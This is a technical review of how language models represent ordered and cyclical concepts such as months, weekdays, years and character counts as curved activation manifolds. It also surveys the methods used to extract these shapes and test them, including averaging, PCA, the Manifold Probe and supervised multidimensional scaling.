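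However, the simulation assumes its forces. It shows that a curve ripples when neighbouring points attract and other points repel in a small space, but not that training applies such forces. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions could easily devote more than six to the curve, so the shortage must come from competition with other features. Packing also doesn't explain why a linear map can slide Haiku's whole curve approximately along itself, which the comparison of count and width requires. The wave construction allows this, but the simulation's curves generally do not. Waves explain at most ten percentage points less of the count curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as that number of dimensions can. Part of the gap arises because high counts take up less of the curve's length than low ones, which evenly spaced waves cannot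 reproduce.

### When does a circle break into units?

A network could divide a quantity among units that each cover a range, instead of tracing a smooth curve. Vision networks do this with the orientation of curves. About ten neurons each respond to their own range of angles, although two neurons could encode the angle as its sine and cosine. Chris Olah and Josh Batson studied this choice with a toy model in a note Anthropic published in May 2023.

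They placed many features evenly around a circle. For each input they drew a random angle θ and a strength m, and the feature at angle a took the value

m cos((a − θ)/ℓ)

if a was within 90ℓ degrees of θ, and zero otherwise. The number ℓ is a length scale. With ℓ = 1, every input activates half the circle, and with ℓ = 1/3 it activates only the features within 30 degrees. A small network then had to compress these values into fewer dimensions and rebuild them, setting any negative results to zero.

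With ℓ = 1, two dimensions are enough. The network can store (m cos θ, m sin θ), take one weighted sum for each feature and remove the negative half of the wave. For smaller ℓ, the hump this circle produces is too broad to match the narrow response. At some length scales, Olah and Batson saw the network represent the circle with discrete units, an effect they called "emergent discretization". They suggested that this might be what researchers mean by features. But they described the results as "extremely preliminary" and saw hints that the discretization at the smallest length scale was a training failure rather than the best solution.

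Haiku's character count is both a curve and a set of units. Ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, cover the range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Adding up the active latents reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Training a crosscoder for sparsity encourages this kind of division, so the latents are weaker evidence of discrete units than neurons would be. But *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that crosscoders of different sizes divided the counts in much the same way, so the division is not arbitrary.

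### Shapes inherited from text

Curved manifolds also appear in models that have no attention heads and no hidden layers. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. Earlier work had shown that the standard algorithm, word2vec, makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate

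log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_ij is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each appears at all. The expression is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

How often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February occur together about as often as July and August. In the table of dot products for the twelve months, each row is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are waves. The months then have coordinates proportional to cos z, sin z, cos 2z, sin 2z and so on, like those of the rippled circle, which has frequencies 1 and 3.

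The way co-occurrence declines with distance determines the size of each wave. Karkada and colleagues found that it declines roughly exponentially for both months and years. On a circle of total length 2, with a decline over a typical distance σ, the n-th wave has amplitude

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

If σ is large, the variance falls roughly as 1/n², so the second wave has about a quarter of the first wave's variance and the third about a ninth. A plot of the first two components shows a clean circle, and the ripples appear only in later components. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve whose frequencies are not whole numbers.

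This account changes what a bend can tell us. With enough dimensions for all the waves, the similarities simply reproduce the exponential decline, without ringing, and yet the curve still bends through every one of those dimensions. Bending alone is therefore no sign of a shortage of space. (PCA can also draw waves from almost any data that vary smoothly.)

The predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes matched those of embeddings trained on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, although the predicted overall scale was often wrong. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, had similar shapes. In the word embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles about those years breaks the regular pattern. Packing doesn't easily explain a kink at a particular date, but we would expect one if the curve reflects patterns in the text.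 Gemma processes each digit as a separate token, so its activations for years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, are more similar than the theory predicts.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months by replacing the co-occurrence of every pair of months with its chance value. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In their model, the yearly wave grows stronger with the number of seasonal words, while the replacement changes only 144 entries of the co-occurrence table. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

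The seasonal words also connect this explanation to readout. A month's dot product with "ski" must be high in winter and low in summer, while its dot product with "hurricane" must peak at another time. A different function of the month must therefore be readable for each word, and the text determines which functions. The waves can also be combined to read the value itself. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe for the year approximates the straight line f(z) = z by a sum of waves, and becomes more accurate as it uses more components. A rippled curve should therefore allow an accurate linear probe.

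### Data and available space together

Statistics alone do not determine the shape. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress and rebuild lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. They found that overlap between features can help when words are correlated, whereas the usual account of superposition treats overlap as noise that the network must filter out. If "December" is present, it adds to the rebuilt value for "Christmas", which is probably present too. The network hardly recovered "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in 81% of real passages containing the word, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction.

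When the network had 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the months formed a circle. With more dimensions, the months moved into perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared, while the first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. Twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle showed the same pattern. They formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs when it had between six and ten, and separate directions when it had all 12.

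Karkada and colleagues' embeddings, by contrast, keep the circle even with unlimited space, because they are trained on a different objective. A word embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrences between words, whereas an autoencoder has to rebuild each word, which it can do perfectly by giving every word a separate direction if it has enough room. A language model has a third task, predicting the next token. Its training rewards it for using correlations between words, so the circle may well survive with ample space, but neither experiment settles this.

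Some circles and maps arise even when no inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, such as north-west. Each pair of the 1,000 cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still learned a map. Linear probes fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 22%. They call such features value-coding, because the network needs the value for its computation. They contrast them with presence-coding features, such as whether a word appears, which form circles or clusters only through correlations and lack of space.

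The city task does have statistical structure, since two neighbouring cities have almost the same direction from most others. But this structure lies in how answers relate to questions rather than in which inputs occur together. Similarly, no token states how many characters a line contains so far, so the character count curve cannot come from the co-occurrence of words for counts. Haiku has to compute the count from the lengths of the tokens, and learns to do so because it helps predict line breaks. Readout and packing are therefore better explanations for that curve, while co-occurrence is a more likely explanation for months and years.

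## How are a known feature's activations collected and isolated?

Researchers find the circles for months and the curves for years and character counts with much the same procedure. Starting from a known feature, they choose inputs, a layer and a token, and label each activation with the feature's value. They then usually average the activations that share a value and project the result onto a few directions. Each step discards some of the information in the activations, so these choices can change the resulting shape.

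### Templates and natural text

The simplest inputs come from a template, a sentence in which only the value changes. Bhalla and colleagues used one template per feature to map temperatures, ages and years in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The template for ages was "They are {age} years old", filled in with 99 different ages. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) takes the same approach to models that generate images. It uses 50 prompts per concept, written from shared templates so that only the concept word differs between concepts.

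A shape that appears with one template may not appear with others. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and headlines. In the 70-billion-parameter version, putting a question about the location or date before the name made little or no difference to accuracy. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy, and writing the name in capitals lowered it by a smaller amount. The night-sky sphere depended much more on the prompt, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for it in only eight principal components, whereas a probe can use every direction. Other content can push a feature out of the leading components even when a probe could still read it.

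Natural text shows how a feature behaves across ordinary contexts, but with far more unrelated variation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day, and recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activation at that name. The averages for the seven days form a circle, but the activations for any one day are scattered around their average at a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius. The averages for neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the activations for different days overlap.

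### The layer, the token and the label

In a transformer like Llama, the activation at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The feature's value is present from the start at its own word, but it reaches later tokens only through attention heads. Bhalla and colleagues read every activation at the last token. In their template for temperature, that token is "outside", so their curve describes what the model carries forward about the temperature, not how it represents the number itself. Gupta and colleagues read activations from the web excerpts at the day's name, where the circle is clearest.

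When a word, name or passage spans several tokens, researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to use and whether to average them. Hu and colleagues average over the pieces of a word, while Gurnee and Tegmark take the last token of a name. For whole passages, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) mainly uses the last token and compares it with an average over all tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of headlines better from a full stop after the headline than from its last word, which suggests that punctuation marks store a summary of the preceding text.

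The layer matters because a model computes some features gradually and prepares its output towards the end. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes improved through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows the weekday circle in many, but not all, layers of two models. The models were answering arithmetic questions about days, and much of the straight-line structure in the plots came from the other quantity in the question.

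Wurgaft and colleagues used similar questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", and read activations from layer 28 of 32. Gupta and colleagues found that the seven day names together have 74% of the next-token probability at the point where the model answers these questions, but only 2% at the point where they read activations from their own template sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". A circle in the activations just before the answer may therefore represent the possible answers instead of the days in the text.

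The label should match what the activation encodes. Wurgaft and colleagues label by the correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" are both labeled Wednesday. This label may not fit when the model answers wrongly. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) examines cases where two models answer the same question differently. Each model's activation was closer to its average activation for the answer it gave than to its average for the other model's answer.

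A label can also correlate with a simpler property of the token. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* labels each token in sequences of brackets with its nesting depth. Probes reached at least 99% accuracy on the tokens used for training, but only 53% to 57% on new ones. This is probably because certain bracket characters often occur at certain depths, and the probes learned the characters. Averaging activations by depth label would also mix the effects of depth and character.

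### What averaging removes

Averaging requires the other content to be independent of the feature's value. Even then, some sampling error remains, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With a scatter of 0.65 radii, the average of 100 independent excerpts would typically be off by 0.065 radii. If the other content depends on the feature's value, averaging more examples doesn't remove the bias this causes.

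Suppose a model places the seven days at evenly spaced points φ(day) on a circle of radius 1, and informal text adds a vector s of length 1, perpendicular to the circle's plane. If 80% of the weekend examples are informal but only 20% of the Monday to Friday examples are, the average is φ(Saturday) + 0.8s for Saturday and φ(Monday) + 0.2s for Monday, plus a constant that all days share. The weekend averages are shifted by 0.6 along s relative to the others, even though the model represents the days themselves as a perfect circle.

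The problem would be hard to see in a plot, because the first two principal components of these seven averages still account for 98% of their variance and the points form an almost round loop. But the first component now leans 18 degrees out of the circle's plane towards s. When we project single activations onto it, the activation for an informal Tuesday is 0.31 closer to the weekend than the one for a formal Tuesday.

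If half the examples for every day were informal, each day's average would shift by 0.5 along s and the circle would keep its shape. A researcher who suspects the problem can create this balance by averaging each day's formal and informal examples separately, then averaging the two results.

Gupta and colleagues balanced all the preceding text across the days of the week without having to know what it contained. They replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six days, so that every context occurred with all seven. They then subtracted the mean of each context's seven activations from each of the seven. If an activation is the sum of a part due to the day and a part due to the context, this removes the context part exactly, and all the resulting activations for the same day should be identical.

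The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, leaving about one eighth of the variance, and seven separate clusters appeared. The remaining scatter reflects contexts that change the effect of the day instead of just adding to it. The additive model is therefore a good approximation in this plane. The drawback is that people would rarely write some of the altered texts, such as an excerpt ending in "Easter Thursday".

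Another check is to rebuild the averages from different inputs. *The Shape of Wisdom* averages activations over questions with the same answer, but these questions also share a type of fact, and often a wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages made the model's answer 94% readable at 90% of the network's depth. This fell to 91% when the averages came from questions about one type of fact and the test questions were about others. Using different wordings made almost no difference. The averages therefore depend little on these shared properties.

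### Projecting onto a few directions

PCA picks up variance from any source, not just the feature. Gupta and colleagues ran the sentence "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times and all seven days. The first principal component of the individual activations mostly encoded the time, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third. A plot of the first two components would have shown the circle edge-on, with its points spread out by time. Averaging each day's activations over the 22 times before applying PCA avoids this, because every day occurs with the same times.

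PCA on averages also has limits, because seven averages span at most six dimensions, however many the individual activations occupy. Choosing the directions on some of the data and plotting the rest helps prevent chance patterns from creating the shape. Gupta and colleagues used a random third of their excerpts to find the plane of the circle, then examined the other 32,799 in that plane.

To get a curve, Wurgaft and colleagues reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, average those that share a value, and fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) uses a similar method for the time horizon of a prompt. PCA suppresses noise, but it also removes any feature too weak to appear in the leading components. The researcher chooses the order in which the spline visits the averages, so a smooth curve is no evidence that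 the activations follow that order. Gupta and colleagues tested the order separately and found that the shortest closed route through their seven averages follows the calendar.

### The Manifold Probe

Averaging works poorly when values rarely repeat. Few places share the same latitude and longitude, for example, and grouping them into larger areas loses detail. The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced in May 2026, instead fits smooth functions of the value to all the examples at once.

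An ordinary linear probe predicts the value z by w·x + b, where x is the activation, w the weights and b a constant. The Manifold Probe replaces z with a function f(z) and learns the function together with the weights. This reveals which functions of the value are easiest to read from the activation. To find each function, the probe minimises

Σᵢ ( f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b )² + λ_w ‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

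where the sum runs over the examples. The function must have a mean of zero and a mean square of one, or the probe would choose f = 0, which is trivially easy to predict. Each new function must also be uncorrelated with the previous ones.

The term with λ_w discourages large weights, as in ridge regression, a standard way to keep a probe from fitting noise. The last term, the roughness penalty, depends on the second derivative f″, which is zero for a straight line and large where the function bends sharply. Doubling the frequency of a wave multiplies the penalty by 16. The penalty stops f from following the quirks of individual examples, but it also makes the curve's smoothness partly an assumption.

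Finding the best f and w together looks like a hard search, but the problem has an exact solution. Modell writes f as a weighted sum of fixed functions,

f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + … + βₘhₘ(z)

and uses cubic B-splines, which are smooth, overlapping bumps, for the h's. Let H be the table of each bump's value for each example, and X the table of activations, both with their column means subtracted. For any given β, ridge regression supplies the best weights w. Substituting them leaves a loss of βᵀMβ, where

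M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S  and  A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ

Multiplying a list of target values by A gives the ridge regression's predictions of them, so I − A gives the errors. The matrix S expresses the roughness penalty in terms of β. With n examples, the condition that f has a mean square of one becomes βᵀΣβ = 1, where Σ = HᵀH/n. The solutions are the eigenvectors of

Mβ = νΣβ

The eigenvector with the smallest ν gives the function with the lowest loss, the next smallest gives the second function, and so on.

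In practice, Modell alternates between fitting w with f fixed and fitting f with w fixed. This converges to the same solution under mild conditions and makes it easy to choose both penalties from the data, separately for each function.

The second stage finds the direction in which each function moves the activations. For the k-th function, this is

u_k = (1/n) Σᵢ f_k(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean activation. The estimated manifold is then the set of points u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z) as z varies. The second stage is necessary because the weights that read a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. For example, suppose a feature of strength a contributes a·(1, 0) and another of strength b contributes b·(1, 1). The weights (1, −1) recover a whatever b is, but they point 45 degrees away from (1, 0).

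Modell proves that, with unlimited data and no penalties, the two stages recover the feature manifold up to a constant shift. The proof assumes that the additive model holds and that the value is independent of all other content. The informal weekends example violates the independence assumption, so the Manifold Probe doesn't solve that problem. It could detect "weekend" partly from the informal style, and the directions u would then include some of s.

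### Dated works and American places

Modell applied the method to songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and to American places, all taken from two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. The inputs were short strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and the activations came from the last token at each layer of Llama 2-7b. Half of each dataset was used for fitting and half for testing.

For the works, the most readable function was very close to the release year in every layer, so it did about as well as an ordinary ridge probe for the year. For the places, the most readable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and three functions of location stood out from the rest in all layers. The functions for decades and single states described earlier came from layer 16. As with the ordinary probes, readability rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled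 off. Modell also used the fitted curve to steer the years that the model gives for songs, films and books.

The independence assumption may not hold for the works. Gurnee and Tegmark note that songs, films and books are unevenly distributed over time in their data. They also found that the first several principal components of their datasets separate different types of entity. Modell's curve for time may therefore include some of the difference between types of work, such as songs and books.

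The method also needs many examples relative to the number of dimensions. Llama 2-7b has 4,096 dimensions, and half the works provide about 14,750 examples. Modell estimates that the largest current models might require tens of thousands of examples, and suggests reducing the dimensions with PCA if fewer are available.

### Linear probes and one classifier per value

An ordinary linear probe needs less data and is enough to show that a value is readable. On Llama 2-7b, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes reached an R² of 0.79 for the works and 0.80 for American places. Small neural networks did slightly better than the linear probes for places and worse for works. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, or at least make them linearly readable. The Manifold Probe's results better fit the weaker claim, that they are linearly readable,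 because the decades could not also be readable if the years lay along a straight line.

A linear probe can also produce a map that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a model that has a separate direction for each country but no representation of latitude. A probe could add up these directions, each multiplied by the country's latitude, and would then place every city at the centre of its country. To test for this, they left whole countries, states or decades out of the probes' training data. The errors grew, especially for places, but in most cases stayed well below those of random guesses. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has a map. The Manifold Probe does not settle whether it does, because functions that pick out single states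 would also appear if each state had its own direction.

Another option is to divide the feature's range into steps and train a separate classifier for each. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) does this for a language model's representation of the mean of a Gaussian distribution, with classifiers for means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700. The weights for 350 could be replaced by a blend of those for 300 and 400 without retraining. This is a useful test of continuity because training doesn't force neighbouring classifiers to resemble each other, whereas the Manifold Probe assumes smoothness. But each classifier has fewer positive examples, and the steps limit the resolution. The weights also describe only how to read the value, so the curve they trace may differ from the feature manifold.

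### When formatting dominates

Wording and format can affect activations more than the feature does. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which two-step questions a language model would get wrong, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They recorded the activation for each step on its own and measured how much the two activations point in the same direction. They hypothesized that a large overlap causes interference, and so more errors.

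In Llama 3.2 3B, the raw activations clustered by prompt type and task family, and the overlaps mainly reflected which clusters the two steps came from. Lu and colleagues scored their predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve. The model failed on 78.4% of the questions, so a random ranking would score 0.784. Ranking the questions by raw overlap scored 0.778. Subtracting each cluster's mean from its activations raised the score to 0.873. It also changed the correlation between overlap and correct answers from 0.178 to −0.210, giving it the negative sign that Lu and colleagues had predicted.

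The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Among questions from the same pair of clusters, a larger overlap went with more errors. But the pairs differed in both typical overlap and accuracy, so combining them hid this relationship. Lu and colleagues identified the clusters by looking at plots, so the correction depends on their judgement.

Centring within clusters can also remove part of the feature. Suppose we centre the formal and informal examples of the seven days this way, with equally many examples per day. The informal cluster contains more weekends than the formal one, so its mean lies closer to the weekend side of the circle. Subtracting the cluster means removes the informal direction, but it also pulls the weekend averages about 0.4 towards the other days, which flattens the circle. We can avoid this by averaging each day's formal and informal examples separately and then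 giving the two averages equal weight, but only if every day has examples of both.

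## Does the shape match the structure of the concept?

Researchers interpret the points or curve they obtain by comparing them with a structure they propose for the concept, such as a line for years or a circle for dates. The two may agree only in how the values connect, so that a cyclical concept gives a closed loop. They may also agree in spacing, so that a decade covers the same length of curve in the 1910s as in the 1980s. Modell and colleagues formalized both comparisons.

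### Matching the connections

A feature's values, together with a distance d(z, z′) between any two of them, form a metric space. If the values are years, the distance can be the number of years between them. If they are days of the year, it can be the number of days between them going the shorter way round the calendar, which puts 30 December three days from 2 January.

Modell and colleagues hypothesize that a continuous function φ maps each value of a concept to its own vector of length one (the continuous correspondence hypothesis). If this is true and the set of values is compact, the manifold must have the same topology (the same connections and holes) as that set. An interval of numbers, for example, is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.

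Compactness matters because, without it, a continuous one-to-one map can change the shape of a set. For example, wrapping the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 once around a circle is continuous and one-to-one, but it turns a segment into a loop. The inverse is not continuous, because it sends close neighbours on either side of the point where 0 lands to opposite ends of the segment. Adding the endpoint 1 makes the set compact, but 0 and 1 then land on the same point, so the map is no longer one-to-one. A continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets. If the whole set of values is compact, φ therefore sends closed sets to closed sets, which is what a continuous inverse requires.

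An open curve matches the topology of a concept if the concept's values lie along it in the right order. Modell and colleagues tested this for the years of the twentieth century in the language model GPT-2 small. They used an SAE to isolate the part of the layer 7 activations that encodes the year, linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured each point's distance from 1900 along these links. Ranking the points by this distance put the years in almost perfect chronological order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99 (1 is a perfect match).

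They also studied text embeddings from another OpenAI model, which turns each whole text into a single vector. The embeddings of colour names formed a bent loop in the order of the colour wheel, and those of dates formed a bent loop in calendar order.

### When do lengths agree?

The continuous correspondence hypothesis leaves the network free to stretch some parts of a curve and compress others. To say something about spacing, Modell and colleagues add the hypothesis that cosine similarity reflects distance, at least for close values. Formally, whenever d(z, z′) is below some small limit,

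cos( φ(z), φ(z′) ) = g( d(z, z′)² )

where cos(·, ·) is the cosine similarity, g has continuous second derivatives, and g′(0) is negative. The demanding part is that one function g must work everywhere. A step of one year has to lower the similarity by the same amount in 1910 as in 1980.

Their Theorem 1 states that, under both hypotheses, a path of length L(η) through the values corresponds to a path on the manifold of length

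L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(η)

The factor is the same for every path, so the shortest path between two values corresponds to the shortest path along the manifold between their points. We can therefore recover the distances between values, up to a choice of unit, by measuring lengths along the manifold, even if g is otherwise unknown. Mathematicians call this an isometry up to scale.

The proof cuts the path into many short steps. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity c are √(2(1 − c)) apart. Expanding g around zero, where g(0) = 1, gives the squared length of a step on the manifold:

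‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = −2g′(0) d² − g″(r) d⁴

for some r between 0 and d². When d is small, the last term hardly matters, and the step is about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. The error in its length is at most a constant times d². With n equal steps, d is at most L(η)/n, so the total error is at most a constant times L(η)²/n. This vanishes as n grows, while the sums of the steps approach the lengths of the two paths.

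The rippled circle, whose similarity function is (cos d + cos 3d)/2, shows what the theorem allows. For small d, the function is approximately 1 − 2.5d², so g′(0) = −2.5 and the ripple lengthens the loop by a factor of √5. Ringing makes straight-line distances on this loop misleading. Values 60 degrees apart are 1.58 apart in a straight line, but values 120 degrees apart are only 1.22 apart. Along the loop, the distances are 2.34 and 4.68, which have the correct ratio of 1 to 2.

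The theorem requires a finite g′(0), which is not guaranteed. If similarity followed an exact exponential, like the decline in co-occurrence that Karkada and colleagues use to model months and years, it would have a sharp corner at zero and fall in proportion to d instead of d² nearby. The length of a short step would then be proportional to √d, so cutting a path into four times as many steps would double its measured length, and repeated cutting would increase it without limit. Word embeddings with finitely many dimensions avoid this because they contain finitely many waves, but the length of their curves depends on how many of the finer waves a researcher keeps. Evenly spaced values would still give steps of equal length, so path lengths proportional to distance do not by themselves confirm the hypothesis.

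### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the second hypothesis with two plots. If the hypothesis holds, cosine similarity plotted against squared distance should decline near zero, and estimated path length plotted against distance should give a straight line. They estimated path lengths from nearest-neighbour links, which can produce large errors if a link cuts across a gap in the manifold.

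The number of years between two dates did not match their distance along the curve, because recent years were too far apart on it. Modell and colleagues then placed each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. Plotted against distances on this scale, path lengths along the curve fitted a straight line, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Both scales put the years in the same order, so no test of topology could have distinguished them.

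For dates, path lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with distances around the calendar. The cosine similarity of dates far apart did not follow the circle, but the hypothesis covers only values that are close together. Modell and colleagues call the match between colours and a circle of hues only weakly plausible.

Correlations this high are weaker evidence for a particular scale than they seem. Even if the path lengths followed the logarithmic scale exactly, their correlation with plain differences in years would be about 0.93, because any two distances that respect the same order tend to rise together. The shape of the plot and the comparison with other candidate scales are more informative than the coefficient.

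The matches for dates and colours also depend on projecting the embeddings onto their first few principal components. Modell and colleagues found that simple distances generally fit only after this projection. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because these often show clear structure. A model may well treat two dates as similar for reasons other than the calendar, such as both being public holidays, in which case the calendar circle describes only part of how it represents dates.

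### Choosing the distance after seeing the data

We can always make a distance fit a curve perfectly by defining the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. A good fit is therefore evidence only if the distance is simple or is justified independently of the curve.

The logarithmic scale is simple, and the release year gives a reason for its constant. But Modell and colleagues adopted it after the plain scale had failed, and tested it on the same activations. A stronger test would choose the formula in advance and apply it to other models. For example, log(2024 − year) should fit the years in a model released in 2024 better than log(2019 − year) does.

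They acknowledge that picking distances by hand does not scale, and that there is no obvious starting point for features such as emotions. Psychology does have one candidate, a space that describes emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activating they are). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the arrangement of emotions in language models with this space. The emotions form a V, as we would expect if strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be arousing. Isomap, a method that measures distances along nearest-neighbour links, appears to straighten the V, and captures more of the structure in one dimension than a method based on straight-line distances. With more dimensions, the bend was weak enough that straight-line distances were still an adequate basis for analysis.

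The Manifold Probe doesn't require a distance between values, but its roughness penalty depends on the scale used to measure them, because a function that bends gently in years can bend sharply in log(2019 − year).

A model's own outputs can also supply the distance. Wurgaft and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using their arithmetic questions about weekdays and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to all the candidate answers, then fitted a curve through these averages, just as they did for the activations. They measured lengths on the output curve with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. These lengths closely tracked the lengths on the activation curve:

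| Concept | Correlation using lengths along the activation curve | Correlation using straight lines between activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

This test doesn't require choosing a distance between weekdays, but the result is weaker than it appears. The activations came from a late layer, where we would expect them to resemble the outputs. The researchers also fixed the order in which both curves pass through the values, so each length is a sum over the same intervals. The two lengths would therefore rise together even if the sizes of the intervals were unrelated. Comparing only the intervals between neighbouring values would be a harder test.

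*Time in the Residual Stream* uses a similar correlation, but between lengths along the activation curve and distances the researchers assigned to pairs of time horizons. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation averaged 0.81 across layers for prompts that state the horizon explicitly, with almost no trend with depth. In Pythia 12B, it fell steadily with depth, whether prompts stated the horizon or implied it. So a match in one model or layer may not hold in another.

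### Scoring several shapes on the same activations

Testing one proposed structure at a time makes it easy to stop at the first one that fits. Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues introduced in *Shape Happens* (2025), instead scores several candidates on the same activations. Each candidate is a formula for the distance between two labels. With dates scaled to run from 0 to 1, the circle is

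d(y, y′) = 2 sin( π min(δ, 1 − δ) ), where δ = |y − y′|

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius one. For a line, the distance is δ itself. For clusters, it is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 otherwise. The other candidates are a semicircle, logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle, and a "discrete circle", which measures distance around the loop instead of across it.

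Classical multidimensional scaling turns the chosen distances into coordinates for an ideal shape. Let D be the table of squared distances between n examples, and let H = I − 11ᵀ/n, which subtracts means. Then

B = −½ HDH

contains the dot products between the centred coordinates. The leading eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates themselves. Tiblias and colleagues keep three dimensions, the fewest that can hold four equally distant clusters. Ridge regression then finds the linear map W that best predicts these coordinates from the activations. The score depends on the stress, calculated on examples that were not used to fit W:

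S = Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where the sums run over pairs of examples. They report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

Each prompt describes three people doing something at different times and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". Its label is the time given for the correct person. Tiblias and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and for the main comparison they read activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the base versions of three of them.

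The scores below are for Llama 3.2 3B. The last column gives the score of the best shape in a separate run where the researchers shuffled the labels, so there was no structure to find.

| Times in the prompt, and the question | Best shape | Next best | Best shape, shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates: who was first? | Circle, 2.27 | Discrete circle, 2.21 | 1.00 |
| Durations: whose ends first? | Logarithmic line, 2.94 | Logarithmic semicircle, 2.35 | 0.51 |
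| Frequencies: who does it more often? | Logarithmic line, 3.57 | Logarithmic semicircle, 2.02 | 0.52 |
| Births on the day of a historical event: who is oldest? | Semicircle, 1.99 | Logarithmic semicircle, 1.92 | 0.72 |
| Times of day: who was last? | Circle, 1.21 | Discrete circle, 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Dates: who did it in a given season? | Clusters, 6.85 | Semicircle, 6.55 | 1.00 |
| Times of day: who did it in a given part of the day? | Clusters, 6.98 | Circle, 6.94 | 0.96 |

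The same shapes scored best in the other four instruction-tuned models, except that a semicircle scored slightly better than the circle for times of day in Gemma 2 2B. Most base versions also had the same best-scoring shapes. This consistency is good evidence that the scores reflect something about the models or the prompts rather than chance.

Many of the margins are small. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2026), the journal version of the work, Tiblias and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 resampled versions of each dataset. The best shape ranked significantly above the others in every task except one. But more resampling only makes the average score more precise, so the gap between 2.27 and 2.21 is still small.

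The exception was a question about who did something in a cold or warm month. Two labels have only one distance between them, so almost any shape fits, and six of the seven candidates had identical scores.

The best-scoring shape may also fit poorly. For times of day in Qwen 2.5 3B, shuffling the labels lowered the circle's score by only 0.07. A circle was visible in the activations where the time appears in the prompt, but not in those at the end of the prompt. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the current time, which these prompts also mention, may interfere with the time they were looking for.

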